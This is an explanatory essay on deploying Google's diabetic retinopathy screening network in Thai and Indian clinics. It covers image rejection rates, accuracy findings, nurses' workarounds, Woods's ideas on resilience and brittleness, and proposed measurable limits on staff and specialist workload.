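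Over eight months, Beede, Baylor and colleagues regularly visited 11 Thai clinics that used the network, where they observed and interviewed nurses (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

### More than a fifth of the images

Google's system monitors the network's input at runtime with a quality check, which rejects photographs that seem too poor to grade. The network was trained on high-quality scans, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. As a result, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives rejection rates of 8% to 39% for Thailand, a range that presumably reflects differences between clinics.

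At first, a patient whose image failed the check had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for patients who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work, and it frustrated nurses who saw no sign of disease in the rejected image. Some nurses tried to retake or edit the image. Editing seems riskier, because it might get an image past the check without restoring the detail the network needs.

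The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

The system did help when it worked. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede said she was "unstoppable" with the new tool.

### What the accuracy study measured

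A separate study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), tested the network's answers for 7,651 eligible patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The network gave its result immediately, and regional retina specialists also read every image as a safeguard. Another group of specialists decided the correct answers. The table gives the results for sight-threatening disease.

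| Measure | Network | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients found) | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients cleared) | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The network missed 8.6% of the patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 15.2% for the specialists, and raised about as many false alarms.

These figures are close to those from stored photographs. An earlier Thai study, which Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) list in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, tested the same system on images from two rounds of screening. Its sensitivity was 95.0% in the first and 90.1% in the second, with a specificity of about 98% in both. Accuracy therefore fell little with the move to working clinics, whereas the tissue-slide network in WILDS lost 23 points with a change of hospital. The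 quality check may partly explain this, since it rejected many of the photographs least like the training images. Most of the difference between laboratory and clinic was in rejected images and lost time, which an accuracy score doesn't include.

The study also excluded patients whose eyes could not be photographed. Of those included, 31.5% received a referral for disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images.

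In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that the study's second readers were retina specialists, while the graders in Thailand's national programme are not. If those graders took over the second reading, the combined result might be worse. Yuan and Lee also consider several expected benefits unproven, including better attendance at follow-up appointments when patients get their results immediately.

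### Rejection rates in later deployments

Rejected images remained a problem in later deployments. Brant and colleagues checked one photograph from each of 4,537 patients whom the same system had screened in India between 2019 and 2023. The system had rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while a panel of three ophthalmologists found only 13.1% ungradable. The system therefore rejected at least 351 photographs that the panel could grade, though the network might have graded some of them wrongly. It rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients, possibly because older people have more cataracts and their pupils open less.

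On gradable photographs, the network identified 97.0% of severe cases. It gave the rest a milder grade that still led to a referral, so all 146 severe cases were referred. By the zero-failure rule, the true share of severe cases without a referral could be as high as about 2%.

The highest rejection rate comes from Thailand. The review *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 study of Google's system there in which 58.3% of images were ungradable. Staff used drops to widen patients' pupils from April to August but not from January to March. The review does not give a separate rate for each period, so it doesn't show how much the drops helped.

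A low rejection rate isn't necessarily better. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested a different network in India. It accepted all but four of 686 eyes, while human graders found 50 of those eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts. The few rejections made almost no extra work for staff, but the network gave answers for dozens of eyes that people considered unreadable. It also found only 26.5% of cases of diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

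Many accuracy studies exclude ungradable images from their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies did so. A clinic that relied on those studies would not know how much work to expect from ungradable images.

### Brittleness and graceful extensibility

A system that rejects doubtful inputs leaves people to deal with them. Whether the clinic still serves its patients then depends on whether its staff have the time, the authority and another method. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, has studied this kind of problem in many settings. His slides for the FAA (2022) separate four meanings of resilience:

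- rebound, or recovery after a shock, as when a clinic clears the queue after its internet connection returns;
- robustness, or coping with disruptions that the designers had modelled well, such as slight blur;
- graceful extensibility, the capacity to stretch when events go near or beyond what the system can normally handle;
- sustained adaptability, the ability to keep adapting over many cycles of change.

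Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness, which Woods (2018) defines in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* as a sudden collapse when events push a system to its limits and past them. Woods calls the point at which people or equipment have used up their ways of responding saturation. The Surfing Complexity blog post *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains that stretching a system usually requires operators to work out a response to a new failure on the spot and change how the system runs.

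The clinics could already adapt in this way before they started using the network. Nurses normally emailed photographs to a specialist in batches and got answers within one or two weeks. When an image looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message instead and usually had an answer in days, occasionally in hours, according to Beede and colleagues. This worked without a redesign of the screening programme because the nurses could recognise an urgent case and had a faster way to reach a specialist.

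The network graded only images that passed a quality check, and some patients' images failed it every day. Under the first procedure, a small difference in image quality could decide whether a patient got a result in minutes or had to travel to another clinic, whatever the nurse thought of the image. Nurses could retake the photograph, but a nurse with a long queue would soon run out of time to do so.

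The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image together with the patient's records and decided whether the patient needed to come in (Beede 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This reduced unnecessary travel and missed work. In Woods's terms, the clinic borrowed capacity from the specialists before its own ran out, though the specialists can reach saturation too.

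Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. Nurses varied in how well they could read the photographs, and most did not know how to judge the severity of the disease. Some also complained that doctors dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one said. Training would help only if the doctors accepted the nurses' judgement.

### Requirements for the people around the network

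Terms such as "resilient" are too vague for a regulator or health ministry to check, but some of the clinics' needs can be written as measurable limits.

One limit is the highest rejection rate that staff can absorb. If a nurse sees N patients an hour, has s spare minutes in that hour and needs f extra minutes for each rejected patient, the highest sustainable rate is

r = s / (N · f)

Suppose, using hypothetical times, that a nurse sees 24 patients an hour at two minutes each, which leaves 12 minutes, and that each rejection takes four more minutes. The nurse can then keep up with a rejection rate of at most 12 / (24 × 4), or 12.5%. At 20%, the nurse falls about seven minutes behind every hour. At 8% the nurse can keep up easily, but at 39% the extra work takes 37 minutes an hour. An average across clinics would hide this difference, so each clinic has to meet the limit, including on days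 when most of its patients are over 60.

Rates per image also need converting into rates per patient. In the Indian programme, a patient needed a referral if either eye was ungradable. With one photograph of each eye and a rejection rate of 20%, between 20% and 40% of patients would have at least one photograph rejected, depending on how often both are rejected.

The specialists' workload needs its own limit. If Thailand met its target, it would screen 2.7 million people a year. If a fifth of them had a rejected image, each of the 200 specialists would receive about 11 cases every working day. Reviewing the images would take about half an hour, at an assumed three minutes each. Seeing the same patients in person, at 15 minutes each, would take nearly three hours. If the rate were 58.3%, in-person appointments would fill the whole day, leaving no time for treatment. The change from in-person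 appointments to image review was therefore essential for a national programme, as well as kinder to patients.

The fallback also needs a time limit, which depends on the harm that delay can cause. Brant and colleagues note that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, go blind within five years. Waiting a week or two is therefore much less dangerous for a patient than never coming back. In a Rwandan trial that Leigh and colleagues describe, 51.5% of patients who learned their result at once attended a follow-up appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who learned it after three to five days. Sending rejected images to a remote specialist may cause some of the same drop in attendance, because patients go home without a result.

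Missed appointments can matter as much as the network's errors. In the 2025 Thai study, either 70.9% or 77.3% of referred patients in the group without AI attended (the review's table and text disagree). If a fifth of patients with sight-threatening disease had their images rejected and attended at one of these rates, the programme would lose about 5% or 6% of all patients with such disease through rejection. If the network missed 8.6% of the rest, the programme would lose about another 7% through wrong answers. A ministry that checked only the network's sensitivity would overlook nearly half of these lost patients.

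Skills are harder to measure. A clinic needs someone who can take a clear photograph, widen a pupil safely and recognise an eye that needs urgent attention. If the network handles most patients, nurses may get less practice at reading images, although the Thai nurses expected the system to help them learn. A clinic could check this by asking nurses to grade a small sample of photographs before they see the network's grades, then comparing both sets of grades with a specialist's. Brant and colleagues drew about 400 images every quarter to monitor the network, and a programme could use a similar sample to monitor its staff.

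Changes to equipment or procedure can relieve nurses of some of this burden. In *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* (2025), patients in India sat in low light for four to six minutes before the photograph so that their pupils widened without drops. This requires a suitable room and some of the patient's time, but little of the nurse's attention. After a US study found similar problems with image quality, one of its researchers told MDedge that robotic cameras might prevent some operator errors.

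### Does human adaptation excuse a poor component?

One objection to this approach is that it demands too little of the developer. If nurses retake enough photographs and specialists review enough rejected ones, patients get their results and the network appears to work. The developer then has less reason to improve it, and the staff do the extra work unpaid and largely unnoticed.

Woods's work supports part of this objection. In a lecture, Woods argues that systems are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, and that they fail less often than they otherwise would because people make up for the shortfalls. Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems* adds that these adaptations can make a system more brittle later if nobody manages them. A health ministry that saw nurses coping might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it could give them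 more patients.

No component can meet every condition. Another Surfing Complexity post, *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), summarises Woods's two starting assumptions, that resources are always finite and that change never stops. A better network might accept darker photographs, but some patients would still have cataracts, and a clinic would eventually buy a different camera. The Indian network that accepted almost everything shows that loosening the quality check isn't a complete answer either.

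The reply is right, but it justifies relying on people only for conditions nobody could reasonably have prepared for. Poor lighting and slow internet may have been surprises in the first few weeks in Thailand. After that they were known, frequent and measurable, so the clinics needed better rooms, a network trained on such images or software that works offline. Brant and colleagues say that each institution could, in principle, adjust the threshold of the quality check. To make the objection harder to ignore, a ministry could require clinics to record every retake, edited image and specialist review, and set a rejection rate above which the developer has to fix the system.
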